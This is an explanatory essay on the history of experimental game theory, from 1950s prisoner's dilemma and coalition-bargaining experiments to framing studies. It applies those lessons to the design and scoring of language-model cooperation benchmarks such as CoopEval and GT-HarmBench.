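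Alchian and Williams were beginners in this sense, since they played the hundred-round game once. In the earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, fewer than half of the players in games of eight or more rounds followed a threshold strategy in their first game. The retaliation and truces of 1950 are therefore fairly typical of inexperienced players. With practice against new partners, Alchian might have started defecting before round 99, but there is little reason to think he would have come to defect from round 1 in any experiment of practical length. Dresher and Flood were right that equilibrium describes such players badly, but their data could not show whether it describes how people play after a lot of practice.

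### Changing the game for language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models play the same basic games under different rules. Their benchmark, CoopEval, uses four games, including the traveler's dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a fund. The fund grows by half and the players share it equally, so each contribution returns only half a unit to the player who made it. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest a further $4 with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

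The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. They played every possible match-up, including against themselves, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | How it works | Average score |
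|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.07 |
| Repetition | Players keep the same partners and see recent rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | Players change partners each round and see each new partner's recent rounds | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended | Players also see the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
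| Contract | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

Every model except GPT-4o almost always defected in the single games, which are close to Nash's redesign because there is no later round in which to react. But the scores under the other rules show that these models are not uncooperative in general. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support cooperation in equilibrium, if any repeated play is likely enough to continue. A model that defects in a single game and cooperates with a regular partner can be following the theory in both cases.

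The drop from 0.59 to 0.32 or 0.23 when partners change is harder to explain. It resembles the difference between fixed partners and strangers in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, but the models could see their new partner's record, so cooperation could still be an equilibrium. The models responded to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. The score was lower with extended records than with basic ones, but the gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either score.

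Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, using 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that it made little difference to models with fixed partners. With their payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the chance is at least 0.5, and from 0.67 it also passes the stricter test for players who are unsure of their partner. All three values are above both thresholds, so the theory does not predict that cooperation will disappear at any of them. A better test would include values below 0.5, or follow Dal Bó in keeping the probability fixed and changing the payoffs so that the threshold is above it in some games and below it in others.

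### Specifying the game in an evaluation

A prompt for a repeated game should state the number of rounds or the chance that play will continue. Some experimenters fixed the number of rounds but did not tell their human subjects what it was. Dal Bó objects that the experimenter then cannot control what players believe about when the game will end. A model that is not told the length might treat the game as ten rounds long or as endless, so the evaluator cannot tell whether its cooperation departs from equilibrium.

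The way the program carries out the stated ending can also affect play. CoopEval always runs fifteen rounds, although games with its stated chance of continuing would last five on average. People who played several games would soon notice, but the models could not, because the program clears the history between games. Even so, players may behave differently under different ending methods when their incentives are the same. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of running games with uncertain endings and found that people defected more when they expected longer interactions, even at the same discount rate (the rate at which future payoffs lose value). An evaluator could check for a similar effect by ending a sample of the games at random.

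Clearing the history also makes a model start every game without experience of earlier ones. Its cooperation rate in single games is therefore better compared with the 26 per cent of Dal Bó's students who cooperated in their first game than with the 5 to 7 per cent who did so in their tenth. This comparison is still imperfect because the model may have read about the game in training. An evaluator who wants to study learning can put the results of earlier games in the prompt, but should then change the partner each time. Otherwise the separate games become one large game. Nash and three colleagues warned about this problem after their experiments in 1952.

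Many evaluations pair a model with a copy of itself, which raises a problem that Alchian and Williams did not have. The usual argument for defecting treats the other player's choice as fixed. If a model knows that its partner is a copy with the same prompt, it may take its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Suppose the two choices match with probability *q*. With CoopEval's payoffs, the model can then expect 2*q* from cooperating and 3 − 2*q* from defecting, so cooperation looks better when *q* is above 3/4. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory, because neither choice causes the other. To find out whether the model is using it, the evaluator should record what the prompt says about the partner and also test the model against other partners.

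The mix of partners also affects the average. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. This changed how often each model met the others, but not the models themselves. The score in repeated games rose from 0.59 to 0.99, while the score in single games fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Finally, the score has to match the game that the model was told it was playing. Suppose a model plays the 1950 game in Alchian's position against a partner who follows grim trigger, and it cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last. No other strategy would have earned more against that partner, yet an evaluator who compares each move with the equilibrium of a single round will count 99 of the 100 moves as mistakes. The evaluator can avoid this by also reporting how much more the model could have earned with the best strategy against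 the same partner. This is easy to calculate when the partner follows a fixed rule, but when the partner is another language model, the evaluator has to estimate it by trying other strategies against that model.

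## Experiments in which theory allows many outcomes

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, equilibrium theory allows only one result, so an experimenter can check whether the players reached it. Many other games have several equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the players will choose. In 1952 the mathematicians Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering ran experiments with games of this kind, in which players formed coalitions and bargained over the earnings. They published the results in 1954 as *Some Experimental n-Person Games*.

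### Bargaining in coalitions

The researchers told the players what each possible coalition would earn. The players then had ten minutes to bargain freely, and an umpire recorded which coalitions they formed and how the members agreed to divide the money. In other games, as Roth describes, the players did not know who their opponents were and could only bid, accept, decline or counter-bid. The researchers restricted bargaining this way because nobody had a theory that could handle unlimited negotiation. In all the games, players were paid in proportion to their payoffs.

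In *Decision Processes*, a review of the conference volume that contained the paper, Suppes (1955) lists the ideas the four mathematicians were testing. One was the solution von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for games with coalitions. A smaller game than the ones in the experiment shows why this solution was hard to test. Suppose any two of three players can earn a total of 60 cents by joining together, all three together earn the same total, and a player alone earns nothing.

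A von Neumann–Morgenstern solution is a set of divisions with two properties. First, no coalition can move from one division in the set to another in the set that all the coalition's members prefer. Second, from any division outside the set, some coalition can move to a division in the set that all its members prefer. In the example, one solution contains the three divisions in which two players get 30 cents each and the third gets nothing.

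The same game has infinitely many other solutions. In one, player 3 always gets 20 cents and the other two divide the remaining 40 in any way. Replacing the 20 with any other amount below 30 gives another solution. In any division of the 60 cents, at least one player gets less than 30, so every division belongs to at least one solution and no single bargain can contradict the theory. Kalisch and his colleagues admitted that they could not easily say whether their results supported von Neumann and Morgenstern, partly because it was unclear what the theory asserted.

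### Equivalent games that people played differently

The theory does make a definite claim about strategically equivalent games, which are games whose payoffs differ only by a change of scale or by fixed amounts added for each player. In the second column of figures below, player 1 receives 30 cents more, player 2 receives 10 cents less and player 3 receives 20 cents less, whatever the outcome.

| Coalition | Original game, cents | Equivalent game, cents |
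|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 0 | 30 |
| Player 2 alone | 0 | −10 |
| Player 3 alone | 0 | −20 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 60 | 80 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 60 | 70 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 60 | 30 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

Nothing the players do can change the fixed amounts, so in theory they should bargain in the same way in both games. But suppose players 1 and 2 form a coalition and split the payoff they are shown evenly. In the original game they get 30 cents each. In the equivalent game they get 40 cents each, but player 1 would have had 30 without any agreement and so gains only 10, while player 2 gains 50.

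Kalisch and his colleagues ran their four-person games 16 times each, in two strategically equivalent forms, and found that people treated the forms differently. This counts against the theory only if money was all the players wanted. A player who cares how their total earnings compare with others' has different preferences in the two forms, so the games are not equivalent for that player.

Details outside the theory also affected the bargaining, in ways that a table of coalition earnings cannot predict. Where people sat influenced who joined whom, especially in the larger groups. Players also hurried into agreements for fear of being left out, which gave an advantage to whoever spoke up first.

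The results seem to have disappointed Milnor. The blog post *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, in which she writes that the experiments undermined the designers' remaining confidence in game theory as a way to predict behaviour. In a later essay on Nash's work, Milnor wrote that no simple mathematical theory could give a complete answer, because the players' psychology and the way they interact may be crucial. Roth is less negative, describing the support for the various hypotheses as mixed and valuing the paper for its advice on design.

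The researchers advised against keeping the same group of players together, in line with Nash's objection to the 1950 experiment. They also advised using asymmetric games, so that no obviously fair division would let players avoid competing. Roth points out that the first recommendation comes from the theory and the second from the researchers' observation that people in symmetric positions often agreed to equal shares.

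### Luce's objection to averages

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took up the experiments in 1959 and argued that an experimenter cannot test a theory with many equilibria by comparing it with average outcomes. Suppose the three-person game is played three times, and a different pair forms each time and splits the money evenly. Each player gets 30 cents twice and nothing once, an average of 20 cents. All three bargains belong to the first solution described above, but the average does not. Any two players who were offered 20 cents each could leave and share 60.

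The average can also make a wrong theory look right. If all three players had shared equally every time, they would again have averaged 20 cents each, even though no pair had ever excluded the third player. The Shapley value, another of the ideas under test, also assigns each player 20 cents here. It averages what a player adds to a coalition over every order in which the players could join. Average earnings are a reasonable test of the Shapley value, but they cannot show which coalitions formed or how the members divided the money.

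An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing the division in each run with the equilibrium for the coalition that formed in that run.

Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition in a four-person game and earn a total of 1. The predicted division depends on what each pair could earn by leaving. If players 1 and 2 could earn .75 together, players 2 and 3 could earn .75, and players 1 and 3 could earn .50, each pair must receive at least that much to stay. These minimums add up to 2. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the amounts the three pairs receive also add up to 2. Each pair must therefore receive exactly its minimum, which happens only if players 1, 2 and 3 receive .25, .50 and .25.

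If the players instead took .12, .44 and .44, players 1 and 2 would have .56 between them and could gain another .19 by leaving together. Players 2 and 3 would have .88, which is .13 more than they could earn as a pair. A division like this should not last, although with ten minutes to bargain, player 1 might prefer a poor share to the risk of getting nothing.

A test of this kind takes the coalition as given and checks only how its members divide the payoff, so it cannot show whether a theory correctly predicts which coalitions will form.

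### Cues that are not in the payoffs

Kalisch and his colleagues thought people split evenly in symmetric games because it was fair. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that an equal split might also be a way to coordinate. When several agreements are possible and failing to agree would leave them worse off, people look for an outcome that stands out and that they expect others to notice. Game theorists now call such an outcome a focal point. In 1957 Schelling reported how what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents" had answered some hypothetical problems. Roth reproduces two of the problems.

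In the first game, two people separately write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims add up to no more than $100, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. Thirty-six of the 40 respondents claimed $50. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since $50 is both the fair claim and the obvious one.

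The second problem does separate them. Three people each hold one of the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three letters in some order. If all three write the same order, the person whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Agreeing on any of the six orders is an equilibrium, and none pays the players equally. Nine of the 12 people who held A wrote ABC, as did 10 of the 12 who held B and 14 of the 16 who held C.

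The C's chose the order that paid them least, so neither greed nor a wish for equal shares explains their answers. If we draw one A, one B and one C at random from these respondents, the chance that all three wrote ABC is about 55 per cent. Three people choosing among the six orders at random would all agree only once in 36 attempts on average.

ABC and CAB are equivalent in payoffs once the players are relabelled. The respondents used alphabetical order, which the experimenter had introduced by naming the players after letters. Roth asks how the results would have differed if the players had been identified by colours instead. An experimenter who treats labels as arbitrary may unintentionally give the players a way to agree. The answers were hypothetical and the groups small, so the exact proportions matter less than the large gap between 55 per cent and 1 in 36.

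### The Battle of the Sexes

For language models, the best-known test of this kind is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the players choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

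Both players choosing football and both choosing ballet are equilibria of a single round. In a game of ten rounds, any fixed schedule of the two is also an equilibrium, such as football throughout or football and ballet in turn, because a player who departs from the schedule gets nothing in that round. There are 1,024 such schedules, and knowing which round is the last does not rule out any of them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) accordingly counts turn-taking as an equilibrium of the repeated game.

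People often take turns, but this too can depend on something other than the payoffs. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a related game, in which two players must avoid each other while competing for the better of two rewards. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could see each other moving towards their choices on a screen than when they chose simultaneously. Some pairs came close to alternating perfectly.

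Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all of which are now several generations old. GPT-4 did well with a partner who always chose the same option. With a partner programmed to alternate, it always chose the option that would earn it more points if the two matched. They matched in only five of the ten rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points, when following the partner would have earned it 85. Changing the labels, the order of the options, the units of payment or the cover story made no difference. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that matching on the other option earned GPT-4 more, it chose that option every time.

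Insisting on a favourite can be the better strategy if the partner soon gives in, because it then earns 10 points a round, compared with an average of 8.5 from taking turns. But the programmed partner never gave in and kept alternating. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. Yet GPT-4 did not use this pattern when choosing its own moves.

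Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before making its own. It began alternating in round 5, and the match rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent. They also had 195 people play GPT-4, some with the prediction step and some without. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the model more often and scored more when it predicted first.

The match rate does not show who benefited from the improvement. Two ordinary copies of GPT-4 matched in 60 per cent of rounds, while two copies that predicted before choosing matched in all of them. But instead of taking turns, those two copies chose football in all ten rounds, so the first player earned 100 points and the second 70. When a copy that predicted before choosing played in the first player's position against an ordinary copy, it gave way in nine rounds out of ten and earned 63 points to the other's 90. The prediction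 step seems to have made GPT-4 more accommodating, which a user might not want if their agent is negotiating with a stubborn one.

### Newer models

Coordination is still difficult for some newer models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents safety risks as games, includes scenarios with the structure of the Battle of the Sexes. Without communication, models chose the same option in only 47 per cent of them.

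Theory allows that figure, even though it looks like a plain failure. Besides its two obvious equilibria, the Battle of the Sexes has one in which both players choose at random. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, each player picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, so the other earns the same on average from either choice. They then match with probability 2 × (10/17) × (7/17), or about 48 per cent. Each earns 4.1 points a round on average, less than the 7 that even the less favoured player gets when the two coordinate. A low match rate can therefore mean that the models are randomising as this equilibrium requires, or that each keeps choosing its own favourite.

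Repeating each scenario helps to tell these apart. *GT-HarmBench* ran 13 models five times on 278 scenarios of various types and found that 92 per cent of answers matched the model's most common choice for that scenario. If answers to the Battle of the Sexes scenarios are similarly consistent, most of the mismatches come from models that each choose reliably but differ from one another. This would be closer to GPT-4's stubbornness than to the random equilibrium.

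Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. But the coordination category combines six games with different structures. One is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a high match rate means one of them is losing. The frontier models also played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy. So the similar averages do not show that two of these models would settle on the same equilibrium if they played each other.

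*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on a closer successor to Schelling's questions. Other researchers had already put the 28 multiple-choice questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, respondents simply pick an answer, and in another they try to pick the same answer as somebody else. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

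When simply picking an answer, models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to the human level or above it. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument before choosing the first option in the list. That rule can work if both players see the same list, but the researchers had shuffled the options.

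The results for people and models therefore both support Schelling's point, since both groups use cues that are not in the payoffs, though not always the same cues. Models from the same family agreed with each other considerably more than a mixed group did, so an evaluation that pairs a model with its own copy will probably overstate how well the model coordinates with other partners.

### Reporting the spread of results

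Luce's objection to averages applies to these tests. The table shows four ways many pairs of models could play ten rounds of Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes.

| How the pairs play | Rounds matched | Average points per player | A player's points in one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair takes turns | 100% | 85 | 85 |
| Half the pairs always choose football, half always ballet | 100% | 85 | 100 or 70 |
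| Half the pairs take turns, half never match | 50% | 42.5 | 85 or 0 |
| Every pair matches in five rounds, at random on football or ballet | 50% | 42.5 | 35 to 50 |

The averages do not distinguish the first pattern from the second, or the third from the fourth. These differences matter to anyone deciding whether to let such models negotiate, since in the third pattern half of the pairs get nothing. The distribution of results across separate games shows the differences.

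As with Alchian and Williams, the number of rounds is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* therefore treats the whole run as the unit of variation and repeats each 50-round game 10 or 15 times. In some settings, every run ended at exactly the same distance from equilibrium. In others, where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the runs varied a good deal, so the researchers limited their claims. A single run would not have revealed this difference between settings.

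For games in which players only need to match, Aharon and colleagues use a coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If *n* players answer and *m* of them choose a particular option, that option contributes *m*(*m* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), and the index is the sum over all the options. In Schelling's experiment, 36 of 40 players claimed $50, which gives an index of at least 0.81. Calculating the index doesn't require deciding in advance which answer is correct. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) records first whether the players reached an equilibrium and then which one, a distinction that suits games with conflicting interests. The two copies of GPT-4 that always chose football reached an equilibrium every time, but it was always the one that the same copy preferred.

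Evaluators can use strategic equivalence to check both models and their own scoring methods. They can add 10 points to every payoff and see whether a model plays differently, as the people in 1952 did when their payoffs changed by fixed amounts. The score may also change even if the model's play does not. Akata and colleagues divide a model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 5 points and defecting against a cooperator gives 10, so two models that always defect each score 0.5. With 10 points added to every payoff, the same play scores 15/20, or 0.75. A difference in such scores between two games can therefore come partly from where the experimenter set zero.

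## How instructions and presentation change play

The people who agreed on ABC in Schelling's problem relied on letters that the experimenter had happened to assign. Anyone who writes instructions makes many similar choices, such as whether to name the game, whether to call the other person a partner or an opponent, what goal to set, and whether to show the payoffs as a table or a story. By 1960, laboratories running much the same game were reporting very different levels of cooperation, and one explanation was that the experimenters' methods had caused the difference.

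### Telling players what to want

In *Trust and suspicion* (1958), the social psychologist Morton Deutsch reported experiments in which he told players of the prisoner's dilemma what to care about. He asked one group to treat the other player's welfare as equal in importance to their own (cooperative), another to care only about themselves (individualistic), and a third to do well for themselves and also beat the other player (competitive). Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, in *Trust*, report that 89 per cent cooperated under the cooperative instructions and 12.5 per cent under the competitive ones. The rate under the individualistic instructions was in between.

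In Weibull's terms, these instructions change the game but not the protocol. The table shows what each kind of player gets from cooperating and from defecting with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs.

| What the player wants | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest joint total | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | Cooperate |
| Most points for themselves | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Defect |
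| Largest lead over the other | 0 or 5 | −5 or 0 | Defect |

Most players in Deutsch's cooperative and competitive groups chose the dominant action for the goal he gave them, which shows that a sentence in the instructions can override the payoffs in the table.

Deutsch also let some pairs communicate. This raised cooperation among individualistic players, who each get 3 from an agreement to cooperate instead of 1 from mutual defection. It made little difference to cooperative players, who had little room to cooperate more. It also made little difference to competitive players, who gain nothing from such an agreement because neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection gives them a lead.

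Deutsch gave the instructions verbally and, as Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out, did not report checking whether players had adopted the goals. An experimenter can check this by adding Scodel and Minas's game, in which cooperation is dominant. Someone who wants the most points for themselves cooperates in that game and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who wants the highest joint total cooperates in both, and someone who wants to outscore the other player defects in both. An evaluator who tells a language model to maximise its own points can use the same two games to see whether its choices fit that goal.

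### Low cooperation at Ohio State

Scodel, Minas and colleagues (1959), in *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games*, found much less cooperation at Ohio State University. Pairs who played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often fell into long runs of mutual defection. Scodel and Minas thought their subjects wanted to maximise the difference in payoffs. If so, the subjects had brought Deutsch's competitive goal with them, though the way the experiment was presented may also have encouraged it. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* suggests that players give more weight to relative position when an experimenter displays the opponent's result prominently, emphasises rank or describes the game as a contest.

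The Ohio State subjects did respond to payoffs. In 1960 the researchers compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Pairs defected together less often in chicken, and even less often when the researchers made that result worse.

Luce and Raiffa predicted in 1957 that people who played the prisoner's dilemma many times would usually develop "an unarticulated collusion". The low cooperation in experiments of the time seemed to refute them. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960), Lester Lave, an economist writing for RAND, described techniques that had produced enough cooperation to make a case for the prediction. He compared his results with the earlier ones and concluded that differences in technique appeared to account for the contradiction. He traced the main differences to the separate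 interests of economists and psychologists. He wrote about the game again in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1962.

Lave's explanation fits the experiments described so far. A researcher studying how people respond to incentives has good reason to make the payoffs clear and give players time to find a profitable arrangement. A player's wish to beat the other interferes with that kind of study. Deutsch was studying how motives affect trust, so he treated that wish as a condition to create and study. Both designs are reasonable, but their cooperation rates are evidence about different questions.

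Later experiments showed that experimental technique affected cooperation, though often not in a consistent direction. Radlow, Weidner and Hurst (1968) found more cooperation with real money than with imaginary money, but the difference was significant only among players given competitive instructions. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1969) found more cooperation with imaginary money. The length of the experiment also affected the results. Rapoport and Chammah (1965) found that cooperation typically fell at first and began to recover after 50 to 150 rounds, so stopping at round 50 rather than round 300 could produce a different cooperation rate for the same people.

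Laboratories usually differ in several of these respects, so comparing their results cannot show which difference affected play. Showing that requires an experiment that changes only one of them and keeps the payoffs fixed.

### One matrix shown in different ways

The psychologist Dean Pruitt found a way to do this in 1965. In what he called a decomposed game, each choice gives one amount to the player who makes it and another amount to the other player. A player's payoff is the sum of what they give themselves and what the other gives them. Pruitt thought this was closer to ordinary life, where people usually see value in particular actions rather than in combinations of them.

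Keiffer and Deutsch used the method in the late 1960s, after Deutsch had moved to Columbia University, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*. Their basic game was this prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in cents and the subject's payoff listed first.

| | Other chooses green | Other chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject chooses green** | 10, 10 | −20, 20 |
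| **Subject chooses red** | 20, −20 | −10, −10 |

Some subjects saw the full matrix. Others saw one of three decomposed versions, labelled A, B and C here.

| Version | Green gives self | Green gives other | Red gives self | Red gives other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| B | −10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 20 | −30 |

In version A, if both players choose green, each gets 0 cents from their own choice and 10 from the other's, for a total of 10. If only one chooses red, that player gets 10 + 10 = 20 and the other gets 0 − 20 = −20. If both choose red, each gets 10 − 20 = −10. Versions B and C produce these same payoffs, which are the ones in the matrix. Compared with version A, version C adds 10 to what each choice gives the player making it and subtracts 10 from what it gives the other player, while version B does the reverse. In all three versions, switching from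 green to red gains a player 10 cents and costs the other player 30.

A prisoner's dilemma can be decomposed only if the gain from defecting is the same whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so this game cannot be decomposed.

Keiffer and Deutsch's instructions avoided the words "game", "play", "prize", "opponent" and "partner", and told subjects to make as much money as they could. Before starting, subjects had to work out the result of each combination of choices on a practice sheet. They believed they were facing another participant, but for most of the experiment they faced a program. The table shows the average number of times subjects cooperated in 30 rounds.

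| What subjects saw | Program always cooperates | Program copies the subject's last move | Program always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Version A | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Version B | 8.5 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Version C | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Each average comes from only six people. The researchers had planned for every subject to play against each program in turn, but the first program affected how people played against the next, so they analysed only the first 30 rounds. Even so, against the program that always cooperated, everyone who saw version A cooperated at most 11 times, while everyone who saw version C did so at least 17 times. The practice sheet makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

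Keiffer and Deutsch suggested that red looks greedier in version C because a player who chooses it passes up a harmless 10 cents to take 20, visibly costing the other person 30. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and admitted they had no data to support it.

The effect of presentation also depended on the strategy of the other player, which was a program. Version C produced nine more cooperative choices than the full matrix when the program always cooperated, and eight fewer when the program copied the subject. When the program always defected, the presentation made little difference. An experimenter who used only one of these programs could therefore conclude that version C makes people more cooperative, makes them less cooperative or has little effect.

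### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

A game's name can have a large effect on play even when players see the same payoff matrix. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the Wall Street Game for some students and the Community Game for others. About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game.

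The word "community" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect cooperation from the other player, who has heard the same name. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested these explanations with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. The name again affected cooperation when both players chose simultaneously, but not when they moved in sequence or when only one of them controlled their own action. If the name had simply made players want to cooperate, it should have affected those versions too. The results suggest that the name worked mainly through what players expected of each other, much as alphabetical order did in Schelling's problem.

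The effects of stories are harder to interpret than the effects of names. Orwant and Orwant (1970) gave 165 journalism students either ten payoff tables or ten stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In one story, two rival reporters at a warehouse fire had ten minutes until their deadline and only one telephone. The stories produced more cooperation, but the researchers acknowledged that students might not have valued the outcomes in the stories the same as the numbers in the tables. For example, a journalism student may care about a scoop for reasons that the payoffs don't include.

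### Language models with fixed payoffs

Lorè and Heydari (2024) ran an early test of this kind on language models, placing the same games in settings such as a business meeting, an international summit and a conversation between friends. The setting strongly affected GPT-3.5, which showed little grasp of the games' structure. GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the setting and the structure.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of several kinds of presentation separately. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times. They varied the description of the game (standard, moral or risk-related), the format of the persona (the text describing what kind of player the model should be) and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds.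 The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

These figures overstate the typical effect because each compares the two versions that differed most. The framing result for Gemini was not statistically significant, and GPT-5.2 was the only model with a significant effect from the presentation of earlier rounds. The persona results are much too large to be explained by comparing only the most different versions. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of moves with a plain persona and 23 per cent with a more descriptive one meant to convey the same strategy.

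However, an experimenter has to judge whether two personas mean the same thing, whereas they can check that two payoff tables match. A fuller description of a strategic player may suggest ruthlessness that the plain version did not, so some of the 75 points could reflect a difference in content.

Ye and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the opponent. Against four fixed strategies, the same change of persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, far less than when it played a copy of itself. In self-play both copies receive the new persona, and a defection by one gives the other a reason to defect. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. As with Keiffer and Deutsch's decomposed games, the effect of wording against one kind of opponent poorly predicts its effect against another.

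### Labels, scale and stories

Many experimenters try to avoid the problem with plain labels. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* called the actions blue and yellow and did not name the game. But the prompt told the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points", which is close to Deutsch's individualistic instruction. Colours can also carry meanings. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment, green was always the cooperative choice and red the other.

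*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps the labels instead. In its flipped version, a prisoner who "defects" while the other "cooperates" serves five years and the other goes free, the reverse of the usual outcome. A model that works from the stated outcomes should swap its answers along with the words, while one that relies on familiar associations will keep choosing the same word. The swap can therefore distinguish these two kinds of model, which a single set of colours cannot do.

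The size of the payoffs is also part of the presentation. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number produces a strategically equivalent game, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed how much five commercial models cooperated. The study used ten scales and five languages, and the effect of scale depended on the language. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. A researcher who tested personas at only one scale could have drawn the wrong conclusion about their effect.

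Some results are less sensitive to wording. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a public goods game as a community project in which members invested. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5 per cent of its tokens with the original prompt and 94.0 per cent with the new one. The researchers concluded that strategic calculation mattered more than phrasing. That is convincing for Llama but less so for OpenAI's o1-mini, whose rate of free riding (leaving the contributions to others) fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. However, o1-mini was far less cooperative than Llama with both prompts.

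Stories about serious risks may change behaviour even more. In one prisoner's dilemma from *GT-HarmBench*, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75 per cent of the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in only 18 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues, however, found that the Claude and GPT models almost always defected in single games with abstract payoffs. When *GT-HarmBench* presented only the payoffs, most models moved towards equilibrium play. The order of the options had a smaller effect, lowering the scores of advanced models by 3 to 6 points.

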